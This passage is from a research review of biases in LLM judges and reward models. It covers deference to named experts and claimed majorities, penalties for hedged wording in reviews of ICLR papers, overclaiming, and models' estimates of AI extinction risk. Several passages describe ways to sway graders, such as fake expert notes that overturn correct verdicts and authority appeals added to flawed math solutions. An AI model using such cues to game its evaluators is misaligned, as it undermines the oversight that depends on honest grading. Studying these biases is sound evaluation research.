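Language models do not always defer to a famous name or senior rank. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* also attributed the worse answer to a strong current model and the better one to an old, weak model. None of the five 2026 language-model judges showed a bias, though their instructions told them to ignore the names. In AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), *Need or Reputation?*, models playing a professor had to choose who would receive a scarce resource such as an unpublished dataset. Most preferred PhD candidates to tenured professors, though they were deciding who should get access rather than judging the quality of anyone's work.

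*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) used material closer to contested claims. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics, including lockdowns, healthcare systems and Taiwan's sovereignty. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement, once with no author given and once under each of nine attributions, for 192,000 ratings.

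Attributing a statement to "an LLM" changed average agreement by less than one percentage point compared with giving no author. Nationality had a larger effect. With "a person from China" as the author, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6.2 points overall and by 24.4 points on international politics. In one case, its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the author was changed from "a person" to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author should hold the opposite view.

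Germani and Spitale conclude that the models were partly rating whether a statement fitted its supposed author. This differs from deference and could raise or lower a grade. If judges treat research reports the same way, an optimistic conclusion about AI alignment might lose marks under the name of a known pessimist. Nobody has shown that judges do this, and rating agreement with a statement is different from grading the quality of a report.

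### The "expert" label

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested general labels by swapping them. Six judges compared two texts with label A on text 1 and label B on text 2, and then compared the same texts with the labels reversed. The measure was

shift = (how often the judge picks text 1 under label A) − (how often it picks text 1 under label B)

A judge unaffected by labels has a shift of zero. The texts were 100 pairs of forum answers that explain things in simple terms and 100 pairs of short creative pieces.

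The judges preferred "human" to "language model". "Unknown source" came last with the two judges that were also shown that label. Marioriyad and colleagues rank "expert" first, but the evidence for this is thin because it comes only from GPT-4o, and only on the explanations. "Expert" produced a shift of 18 points over "unknown source", and "human" a shift of 7. The researchers did not report a direct comparison of "expert" with "human".

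The size of the shift varied considerably. With the labels "human" and "language model", GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash shifted by 6 points on the explanations, a net change of six choices in a hundred, which could be chance. With the same labels, the six judges shifted by 7 to 45 points on the creative pieces. The largest shift was 74 points, when Qwen3-235B judged creative pieces by "educated" and "uneducated" authors. Averaged over all the labels, judges shifted more on creative writing (23 points) than on factual explanations (18). One plausible reason is that judges rely more on labels when the text gives them less basis for a choice. If so, they would be especially prone to this bias when grading contested claims, but six models from 2025 and earlier are limited evidence.

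The judges also had to explain each choice, but they mentioned the human or machine label in at most 2% of their explanations, and GPT-4o never mentioned the expert label. The exception was education, which Qwen3-235B mentioned in 76% of its explanations on the factual questions but only 13% on the creative pieces. Anyone looking for authority bias in the judges' explanations would therefore miss most of it. Ye and colleagues had found the opposite with invented citations, which their judges openly praised. A citation is part of the answer, so a judge can defend it as a reason more easily than an author label.

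Judges that can check the facts can still defer to authority. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026), Brown, Pahwa and colleagues tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding whether an agent had completed a task. Before each judgment, they inserted a false note that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a judge had otherwise got right.

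Brown and colleagues then tested different versions of the note on one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The note had the most effect when it came from a domain expert and the least when it came from an earlier model judge. Naming a source without giving its opinion had no more effect than an irrelevant note of the same length. More certain wording increased the note's effect.

When either of the two Claude judges abandoned a correct verdict, the records of its work show that it had usually investigated, reached the right conclusion in its own words, and then overruled itself to agree with the note. This happened in 67% of such reversals for one model and 75% for the other. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived but still failed the work.

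Every task in the study had a right answer that the judge could find. On a contested claim, the judge has no such answer to weigh against an expert's opinion, so it might defer more, though this is an inference that the study didn't test.

### Claimed majorities

Newer judges are swayed less by a claimed majority than by a named expert. In the October 2026 rerun of CALM, a claimed majority for the worse answer did not bias any of the five 2026 language-model judges. The paper counts a judge as biased only when the evidence supports confidence that a cue changes at least 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. By the same standard, five of the eight typed decision models were biased, and a claimed 90% majority swayed all eight more than a claimed 60% majority did.

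General ability probably does not explain the difference. Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while two decision models built from it changed 26 and 27 in 100. The increase could come from turning the model into a specialised judge or from how the researchers queried it, but the experiment cannot identify the cause. A developer who trains a judge from a robust model should therefore test the finished judge.

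In CALM, the majority opinion is stated outside the answers being judged. A research agent would have to state it in its own text. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of appeal, among others, by adding it to mathematical solutions that contained errors. In the main comparison, four judges scored solutions from six problem sets, giving 24 combinations of judge and problem set. Appeals to authority raised the average score in 18 of them. Appeals to a majority raised it in only 11, as one would expect if they had no consistent effect.

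The average increases of 2.5% for authority and 1.4% for a majority overstate the effect because they include only the combinations in which the score rose. Averaged over all six sets, Qwen 2.5 72B's scores rose by about 0.9% for authority and fell by about 0.3% for a majority. Any increase is a clear error, because approval from an authority or a majority doesn't change whether a mathematical solution is correct.

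All these tests present a majority opinion about the work being graded, such as that one answer is better or that a solution is correct. In a research report, claims of consensus are usually about the world, as in "most researchers expect current methods to fail". A judge that has learned to ignore opinions about how it should grade could still give a report credit for claims of consensus about the world. None of these studies tested such claims.

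### When is deference a mistake?

Some tests count any deference as an error. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) gives a model the full bias score for following the majority opinion in a scenario, and treats weighing the evidence independently as the correct response. This standard is too strict, because if nine in ten cardiologists favour a treatment, a reader without medical training has good reason to believe them.

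*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for finding wording that biases news readers, flags text that uses a majority to pressure readers or to make disagreement look unreasonable. It does not flag a survey result reported with its sample size and limits.

How much agreement is worth depends on how the experts came to agree. Suppose that each expert endorses a true claim 60% of the time and a false one 40% of the time. If n experts endorse a claim, m reject it and they judge independently, their opinions multiply the odds that it is true by

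1.5^(n − m)

If a claim starts at even odds, ten endorsements and no rejections raise the probability that it is true to about 98%. Six endorsements and four rejections raise it to 69%. If all ten experts endorse the claim because they read the same study and interpreted it the same way, their agreement is worth no more than one opinion, which raises the probability to only 60%.

However, a judge is grading a report, not predicting whether its conclusion is true. How it should respond to a statement about expert opinion depends on whether the statement is true and what it adds to the report.

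An appeal to authority or majority opinion can be true and relevant, as when a report cites a real survey and describes who answered it. An informed reader would want to know this, so it deserves credit like any other accurate evidence. It may also reasonably make the judge more likely to accept a conclusion that the judge cannot assess itself.

A false statement about expert opinion is a factual error and should lower a report's grade. A judge with access to the sources can often catch the error even when nobody can settle the underlying question, because it can check what a survey found. Raising the grade for such a statement is a clear mistake, as rewarding an invented citation would be.

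The hardest case is a true statement that counts the same evidence twice. A report describes five experiments and adds that most experts draw the same conclusion from them. If the experts know only those experiments, and the judge can interpret them equally well, then

P(claim | experiments, expert agreement) = P(claim | experiments)

and the agreement should add nothing. But the judge may not interpret them equally well. Experts may know which methods tend to break, or have seen failures that nobody published, and then their agreement helps the judge to read the experiments. How much credit it deserves depends on how good the judge is. The database judge had counted the rows itself, so an expert's unexplained opinion should have counted for very little.

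The audit by Howell and colleagues shows that the model used prestige, but not whether it gave prestige too much weight. They argue that an author's university gave the model no information about the work, because the text was identical in every condition. That is true within the audit, where they assigned universities at random, but the model was not told about the random assignment. In ordinary use, a university's name might carry some information about things a paper does not show, such as how carefully the team kept its records. Testing whether the model overweighted prestige would require comparing the penalty with how well papers from the penalized universities hold up later.

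Reputation is still worth keeping out of a grade, because readers who know the author's name will adjust for it themselves. If the grade already includes an adjustment, they will count the reputation twice.

### A field with no consensus

Experts disagree about how difficult AI alignment is, so a report that claims a general consensus on it is wrong. This complicates the earlier example, in which a report presents the same findings either under a famous laboratory's name or as what most experts believe. Naming the laboratory leaves the content unchanged if the laboratory produced the findings, but "most experts believe" adds a claim that is probably false or unsupported, and a good judge should mark it down.

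"Most experts" can still be true of a divided field. Six out of ten is a majority, but in the calculation above it raised a 50% probability only to 69%. Even that figure assumes the experts judged independently, which is doubtful if they all treat experiments on current models as a good guide to later models. The majority may also depend on which experts the author counts. Machine-learning researchers in general, alignment researchers and employees of the large AI companies could each lean a different way, so an author can pick the group that supports the conclusion without saying anything false. A fair report states how the experts split, which group was surveyed and when.

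A famous laboratory's name is relevant evidence, but it can count for or against a claim. The company that built a model can test it in ways that outsiders cannot, but it also has a commercial interest in finding that its safety methods work. A judge might therefore give more weight to the company's reports of failure and treat its reports of success with more caution. A judge that raises its score by the same amount whenever it sees the name would be wrong in at least one of those cases.

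A judge can also make the opposite error and lower the grade for any mention of expert opinion, even an accurate statement that researchers are divided. That division is one of the few things about the question that a reader can check. The 2026 judges' bias against citations makes this error a realistic concern. Given three versions of one report, a good judge would rank the one that claims a false consensus last, and the one that accurately describes the split at least as high as the one that doesn't mention expert opinion.

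## Do judges prefer confident wording to hedged wording?

Most of the judges that researchers have tested mark down heavily hedged text. Hedges are words or phrases, such as "may" or "appears to", that lower the writer's commitment to a claim. There is much weaker evidence that judges reward boosters, such as "clearly", which raise that commitment. An honest report on a disputed question usually needs hedges, so a judge that marks them down will tend to penalise accurate statements of uncertainty.

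### Early tests on short answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested the effect of confident and hedged wording on 2,000 answers to factual questions that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o added a phrase such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to each answer, and human annotators tidied up the results. Five judges compared each version with a reference answer and decided whether it was correct. The added phrase didn't change the factual answer, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

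Most of the judges tended to prefer plain answers to boosted ones and boosted answers to hedged ones. Among correct answers written by GPT-4, GPT-4o as judge accepted 92.7% in plain wording, 91.2% with a booster and 73.7% with a hedge. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0%, 90.1% and 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more of these answers when they were hedged. In a separate comparison, Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers hedged GPT-4o's answers.

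These judges are long out of date, and some of the hedges were extreme. For example, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" comes close to declining to answer, and a strict grader might reasonably object to it.

The wording had almost no effect on human graders, who were 87.3% accurate on plain and boosted answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones. But they could see the reference answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises earlier work in which human raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty and missed more factual errors in assertive text. Models trained on such ratings could have learned the same tendencies.

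Reward models are a likely place to find it, because developers train them on human preferences to give each text a numerical score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set out how a reward model that is competent at a task should rank four possible answers:

r(right, plain) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, plain)

All five reward models tested preferred a plain wrong answer to the same wrong answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. Hedging the right answer also lowered the models' accuracy in identifying it by 22.6% on average. Boosters don't seem to raise scores either. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes an earlier study in which reward models scored plain statements above boosted ones and gave hedged ones negative scores.

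The ranking also shows why contested claims are harder to grade. A hedge should slightly lower the score of a right answer and slightly raise the score of a wrong one, but a judge with no answer key can't determine whether the answer is right. It has to grade the hedge on whether it fits the evidence.

### Confident and hedged versions of 504 papers

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested full research papers, which are much closer to what a research agent writes. The study sampled 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, taking 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of 21 subject areas. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident version and a hedged version, with instructions to keep every claim, number, citation and technical term, and about the same length. One passage reads "poses a clear methodological challenge"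 in the confident version and "appears challenging" in the hedged version.

For comparison, Claude Opus 5 also rewrote each paper twice, once in the style of a native English writer and once in the style of a non-native one. Both versions had to be grammatical and publishable, and they differed mainly in range of vocabulary and sentence structure.

Six models then reviewed the versions one at a time, without the authors' names. Each gave an overall rating from 1 to 10 and separate scores for soundness, significance, evidence and clarity. The researchers counted a rating of 5 or more as acceptance.

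| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Ratio | Accepts only the confident version | Accepts only the hedged version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 2.7 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 7.0 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 1.3 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 6.0 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 3.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
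| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 2.9 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

(The researchers calculated the ratios before rounding the percentages.)

All six reviewers preferred the confident versions, and every difference was statistically significant. By the ratio measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most affected. It accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged one. Its average ratings for the two versions differed by just 0.41 points, but many papers were close to its acceptance threshold, so a small difference could change the decision. Gemma and Qwen accepted nearly everything, so their preference hardly ever changed a decision.

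Some of these reversals are due to chance. Gemini's ratings of an identical paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points across repeated reviews, compared with 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap between the last two columns, 5.0 percentage points for Gemini and 18.2 for Claude, is therefore a better measure of the bias than either column alone.

The effect of language proficiency was much weaker. Native-style versions scored higher 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as non-native ones did, and none of the six differences was statistically significant. Claude accepted 7.5% of papers only in the native version and 8.5% only in the non-native one. So rewriting a paper in a different style does not by itself consistently raise or lower its score.

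To check whether the language rewrites were too subtle to matter, the researchers told the reviewers to put substantial weight on style. On a subset of 126 papers, GPT-5.5 then scored the native version higher 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, and the ratio for Claude was 4.3. The reviewers could evidently detect the difference, but it had little effect on their ratings under ordinary instructions.

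The ordinary instructions included a line against giving "vague or unconvincing sections" the benefit of the doubt, which could have led reviewers to penalize hedging. But when Claude reviewed the 126 papers under shorter instructions without that line, it still scored the confident version higher 7 to 9 times as often as the hedged one.

Claude's ratings were also the closest to human reviewers' among the three proprietary models. Its agreement with them was 0.882 on a scale where 1 means identical scores, compared with 0.835 for individual human reviewers against their colleagues. A developer who checked only agreement would have missed that Claude had the strongest preference for confident wording of the six judges.

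The reviewers differ a great deal, and *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason. Its 21 judges compared pairs of answers overall and on 87 separate attributes. After two judges badly affected by answer order were excluded, pairs of judges that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. They often disagreed because they weighted the attributes differently. GPT-5.5 and Claude may likewise detect the same hedges but weight them differently, though nobody has tested this on the ICLR papers.

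### How much hedging did the reviewers penalise?

The two rewrites did not move equally far from the original papers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues counted hedges and boosters per 1,000 words:

| Version | Hedges | Boosters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Confident | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Hedged | 13.6 | 0.7 |

In a 6,000-word paper, that comes to about 9 hedges in the original, 5 in the confident version and 82 in the hedged one. Comparing the two rewrites therefore mostly tests the effect of heavy hedging.

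The scores for the original papers support this reading. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions significantly below the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions above the originals. Claude and Gemini scored them below, and the other two showed no significant difference.

Gemini's average score was 5.29 for the originals, 4.74 for the confident versions and 4.52 for the hedged ones, so something about the rewriting lowered scores more than the choice between confident and hedged wording did. One possible cause is that the rewriting instructions required removing all references to appendices, which may have made the papers look less complete.

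The researchers next used word lists and simple rules to change hedges and boosters separately, and tested three of the reviewers. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores with all three. Claude scored the confident version higher for 39% of papers and the version with added hedges higher for 6%. This split was almost the same as in the main experiment, even though the versions with added hedges had only 7.0 hedges per 1,000 words, about half as many as the fully hedged ones.

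The penalty may level off well before 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, or the judges may have marked down clumsy sentences produced by inserting hedges by rule. The only versions with between 1.5 and 7.0 hedges per 1,000 words were the native-style ones, which also differed in vocabulary and sentence structure, so the experiment can't show where the penalty begins.

Removing boosters from the confident versions had a smaller effect than adding hedges, and the effect was significant only with Claude. However, the researchers removed only 1.8 boosters per 1,000 words and added 6.3 hedges, so the gap may reflect the number of edits rather than a greater sensitivity to hedges. For Claude, removing boosters produced a net loss on 9% of papers and adding hedges a net loss on 33%. Both are about 5 percentage points for each marker changed per 1,000 words. With GPT-5.5, removing boosters made almost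 no difference, so the evidence that hedges matter more than boosters is stronger for that model.

Adding boosters to the hedged versions lowered their scores from all three reviewers. Boosters evidently don't cancel out hedges, perhaps because a passage with both "clearly" and "may" looks muddled.

Counts like these are rough. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which also counts words from fixed lists, warns that this method detects whether a word is present, not what it does in the sentence. For example, the "may" in "participants may leave at any time" gives permission, but this method counts it as a hedge.

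The normal amount of hedging also depends on the subject. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) finds hedges in nearly all articles in most fields, but less often in two journals, possibly because they publish more formal mathematics. A rate of hedging that looks excessive in a paper reporting benchmark results could be reasonable in a report about AI systems that don't yet exist. The ICLR experiment cannot show whether reviewers would adjust for this difference.

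### Overclaiming

On average, overclaiming (claiming more than the evidence supports) doesn't seem to gain authors much, though it should if judges rewarded confidence for its own sake. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, had GPT-4o exaggerate the novelty of 508 accepted papers from ICLR 2024 and then review them. Average scores fell by 0.01 to 0.04 points, which was not statistically significant.

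Exaggerating a paper's claims raised the overall score GPT-4o gave by up to 0.47 points out of 10 when it acted as a meta-reviewer, which also reads the other reviews and the authors' reply. But hiding technical details raised the score by up to 0.48, and adding typos and disorganised text raised it by up to 0.47, so the effect can't have been specific to exaggeration.

Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, argue that such averages hide a weakness. They exaggerated only the abstracts of 300 ICLR papers and tested seven reviewing systems. The average score fell by 0.03 to 0.18 points with six systems and rose by 0.01 with the seventh. But papers that a system had originally scored below its own average gained 0.13 to 0.88 points, while the rest lost 0.04 to 0.54.

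Lower-scoring papers can therefore gain from an exaggerated abstract, but the exaggeration may not be the cause. Suppose that a system's score is

f = q + e

where q is its general opinion of the paper and e is a quirk of its response to the exact wording. Papers with low scores will tend to have had an unlucky e. Any rewrite replaces e with a new value that is usually less extreme, so low scores tend to rise and high scores tend to fall. This is regression to the mean.

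The researchers say they ruled out regression to the mean by turning off random sampling, so that the same text always gets the same score. This makes e repeatable for a given text, but a new abstract is a different text and can still get a different e. The same split between low-scoring and high-scoring papers appeared with all six kinds of edit they tested, including longer abstracts and appeals to the effort behind the work. We would expect this if much of the split came from regression to the mean. They also mention that high scores have little room to rise and low scores little room to fall. Rewriting the same abstracts without any exaggeration would help separate these explanations.

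Stronger evidence that overclaiming can sway models comes from medicine. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 abstracts of cancer trials whose main results were not statistically significant but whose wording overstated the treatment's benefit. Earlier researchers had edited each abstract by hand to remove the overstatement. All 22 models rated the treatment as more beneficial after reading the overstated version. The difference was larger than among human experts, whose ratings differed by 0.71 points on a ten-point scale. Even models that could identify overstated abstracts with more than 80% accuracy when asked showed this effect.

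These are older models, and the edits sometimes changed which results the abstract mentioned as well as the wording. The models also estimated whether the treatment helps, rather than judging the quality of the work as a reviewer would. A judge might mark down an exaggerated report and still treat its conclusion as more likely to be true. On a contested claim, that could affect the parts of the grade that depend on whether the conclusion seems right.

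The peer-review studies are more consistent than they first appear. In both the overclaiming tests and the comparison with original papers, extra confidence had no consistent benefit over ordinary academic wording. Hedging far more than usual did have a large and consistent effect.

### When a hedge is part of the claim

All of this assumes that a rewrite can change the confidence of a text without changing its content. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) makes this assumption when it tells a rewriting model that changing the expressed confidence changes the tone but not the meaning. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026), drawing on the linguist Ken Hyland's work, argues instead that "may" or "suggests" can be part of the claim itself. This is surely right for speculative claims, since "may fail" and "will fail" say different things.

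The objection is somewhat justified for the ICLR experiment. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used AlignScore, an automatic measure with a maximum of 1, to test whether the rewrites were factually consistent with the originals. The confident versions scored 0.965 and the hedged versions 0.895. Removing hedges and boosters before the comparison raised the hedged versions' score only to 0.935, so the hedged rewrites may have changed more than those words.

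Their published examples show how this can happen. In one hedged passage, "we therefore evaluate" became "we therefore attempt to assess", which casts doubt on whether the researchers succeeded. In another, the largest effect "appears to occur" for Claude, although readers can see which number is largest. A reviewer has some reason to dislike such hedges.

But the objection cannot easily explain the scores for evidence. Reviewers were told to judge whether the experiments convincingly supported the claims. If hedging weakens a paper's claims without changing its experiments, the experiments should support those claims at least as well as before. Yet all six reviewers gave the confident versions higher scores for evidence, as well as for soundness and significance. A weaker claim might deserve a lower score for significance, but it is hard to see why it should lower the score for evidence,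 unless the hedges made reviewers doubt that the experiments had been done properly.

This result may not carry over to research agents. The experiment varied how confidently authors described their own ideas and results, but the rewriting instructions left the confidence of statements about earlier work unchanged. An agent's report consists largely of statements about other people's work. A judge might take a hedge in such a statement as a sign of careful reading, or it might penalise it as in the experiment.

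The example report on alignment shows that a small change in wording can alter many things. The first row contains the report's conclusion, and the other rows contain versions of it changed in different ways.

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Base | Current methods may not work for much more capable systems. |
| Different wording | There is clearly a chance that current methods will not work for much more capable systems. |
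| Stated probability | There is a 40% chance that current methods will not work for much more capable systems. |
| Narrower scope | Current methods will not work for at least one much more capable system. |
| Stronger claim | Current methods will clearly not work for much more capable systems. |

The second sentence has a booster but claims about as much as the base sentence, because "clearly" applies to the existence of a chance. The third expresses considerable doubt without a word such as "may". It is also more precise than the base sentence, since "may" could reasonably mean 20% to one reader and 50% to another. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* represents each hedging phrase as a spread of perceived confidence rather than one number. Models also use such words inconsistently. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) finds that their ranking of confidence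 phrases changes from one set of questions to another.

The fourth sentence sounds bold, but a single failure would make it true, so it needs less evidence than an equally confident claim that current methods will fail for all such systems. Counting hedges and boosters would not reveal this difference.

A cleaner test would vary the wording while keeping the claim's probability and scope fixed. "There is a 40% chance that current methods will fail" and "Current methods might fail; the chance is 40%" make the same claim, so a judge that consistently preferred the first would be responding to the wording. A judge that preferred "will clearly not work" to either might also be responding to the claim, because it is stronger.

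Whether that is a mistake depends on what the evidence supports. A simple measure of the mismatch is (q − p)², where q is the probability a report gives that current methods will fail and p is the probability the evidence supports. Suppose that p is 50% and that "will clearly not work" means 98%. The mismatch is then 0.01 for the report that states 40% and 0.23 for the confident one, so the judge should prefer the first. But if a pessimistic judge puts p at 80%, the mismatches become 0.16 and 0.03. That judge could therefore prefer the confident report without preferring confident wording in general. To distinguish pessimism from a preference for confident wording, an experimenter would also need to test a report saying that current methods will clearly work.

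## Do judges hold a view on the disputed question, and does it affect the grade?

A pessimistic judge might grade a pessimistic report higher even if it has no general preference for confident wording. This would require the judge to hold a view on the question and that view to affect the grade. Language models give similar answers to one question about AI risk, but it is much less clear whether such answers influence their grades.

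### How models estimate extinction risk

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered, giving a probability, a 90% interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers had answered the same question.

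| | Models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The comparison slightly exaggerates how closely the models agree, because each model's figure is an average of five runs, while each researcher answered only once. A rough correction, based on the study's figures for how much answers vary between runs, raises the models' standard deviation to about 6 points, which is still only a quarter of the researchers'.

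Estimates varied less among newer models, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 for later ones. Newer models did not give higher estimates, but more expensive ones did. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Price is only a rough guide to capability, but a developer who switches to a stronger judge may also get higher risk estimates. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates.

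Kauk cautions that these answers are not independent judgments. The models have probably learned from published expert surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Their developers' alignment training may also have shaped the answers. Close agreement among 241 models is therefore weak evidence about the risk, and could give users the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among human experts.

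Kauk used a single English prompt and does not treat the answers as beliefs. A model's "view" here means only the answer it tends to give when asked.

### Extinction risk and the difficulty of alignment

The probability of extinction is a different question from how hard alignment is. A simple calculation shows why:

risk from failed alignment = A × F × D

A is the probability that someone builds very capable AI, F is the probability that alignment then fails, and D is the probability that the failure leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment. The risk from misalignment is the product of the three. If A is 50%, F is 40% and D is 50%, the risk is 10%. If A and D are both 95% and F is 11%, the risk is also about 10%. Two models could therefore give the same answer to Kauk's question even if their estimates of F differ widely. Other causes, such as deliberate misuse, would add to the total.

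Experts disagree about several of these components. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, in which 42% agreed that human-level or better AI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. The answers tended to cluster into two outlooks, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted responded, so the percentages are rough.

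Kauk's models also named the most likely cause of a catastrophe, and 88% of their answers were loss of control over AI. But they were told to suppose that the catastrophe had occurred, so a model could give that answer and still rate alignment as likely to succeed. The survey therefore doesn't show how judges would answer the example report's question of whether current alignment methods will work for much more capable systems.

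Models may also have leanings about AI that a question about extinction would not reveal. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised models' salary predictions by about 10%.

### Taking sides as a judge

A model can hold a view on a disputed question without grading by it, just as a teacher can disagree with an essay and still mark it fairly. The model's stated view is the answer it gives when asked the question. Its graded view is the conclusion it rewards when everything else about the work is equal, so measuring it requires comparing grades for work that differs only in its conclusion.

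*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) compared how models answer contested questions with how they judge arguments about them. The researchers collected about 900 questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas, political controversies and unsolved scientific problems, each with two opposing answers. Five models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, first answered the questions and could reply that the matter was debatable. Each model then judged two short arguments, one for each side, written by another copy of the same model. The researchers counted a tie or two equal scores as neutral.

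The models were generally most neutral when they answered the questions themselves and least neutral when they compared two arguments directly. When they scored each argument separately, they were still less neutral than when answering on political controversies, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems, though they often gave equal scores when both sides argued well. So a model that gives a balanced answer to a question may still take sides when it judges other people's answers.

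When scientific evidence was mixed, as on whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections, the judges tended to favour "no". If judges of research reports do the same, the wording of the question could affect their grades. They would tend to favour the pessimistic report if asked whether current methods will work, and the optimistic one if asked whether those methods will fail.

Taking sides does not prove that a judge has a view. The judge may have chosen a side because its argument was better, and even a judge that picked winners at random would count as taking sides under the study's measure. The same model wrote both arguments, so it might have written a stronger one for the side it already favoured.

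In a small additional test, the researchers replaced the arguments with one-word answers such as "yes" and "no", so that only the stance differed. GPT-4o scored these answers very low and became extremely neutral between the stances. This suggests that a stance alone did not earn a higher grade, although such low scores leave little room for a preference to show.

The researchers also had models debate each question before a judge. They conclude that judges keep their initial stance whichever models are debating. Their evidence is that each judge declared ties about as often with different debaters, but the frequency of ties doesn't show which side won the other debates.

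### Debaters who argue against their own views

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first checked the debaters' views by asking four models 300 subjective questions five times each, then again in different words. They dropped every question on which any model changed its answer, which left 145. A model's stated view can therefore depend on the question's wording, so a survey with one prompt may not capture it well.

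The models then debated the remaining questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Debaters won more often when they argued for their own view. In a separate test, GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments written by the same model, one for that model's view and one against it. GPT-5-chat preferred the arguments against the model's view and rated them clearer and more relevant.

Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's own view may produce more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people, but they are unsure whether the comparison holds for AI. Another possible explanation for the debate result is that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared the debaters' views and favoured the same side whoever argued for it.

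The judge's verdicts are consistent with this. In debates where both sides presented their arguments at the same time, it made 24 judgments on each question, and on average 84.5% of them favoured the same side. In 24 coin tosses, the more common side would come up about 58% of the time on average. Carro and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs affected its verdicts, but they did not measure those beliefs. The consistency may also arise because one side of a question is easier to defend, as they acknowledge for the less ambiguous moral cases.

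If both judges shared the debaters' views, Claude 3.5 Haiku's view may have affected its verdict on who won, while GPT-5-chat still gave arguments it disagreed with higher ratings for clarity and relevance. That would favour rubrics with specific questions over a single overall verdict, but the two tests can't establish this because they used different judges and tasks.

### Scores for opposing political statements

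We can't ask a reward model for its view, but its scores can still favour one side. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) came closer than the debate studies to changing only the stance. It used 13,855 pairs of short political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the pairs, with instructions to match their style and length.

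All three publicly available reward models in the study gave left-leaning statements higher average scores. The preference was especially strong on climate change, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation. A judge's general leaning may therefore be a poor guide to how it grades a particular question.

The researchers also trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used everyday and scientific facts and removed the little political material they found. These models favoured left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases, so training a judge on factual accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will be neutral on disputed questions.

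Some of this preference might be justified, because the statements in a pair give different reasons and can differ in accuracy as well as stance. Each statement is also a single sentence, which gives a judge much less to assess than a research report. None of the results concern AI risk.

### Preferences that affect other judgments

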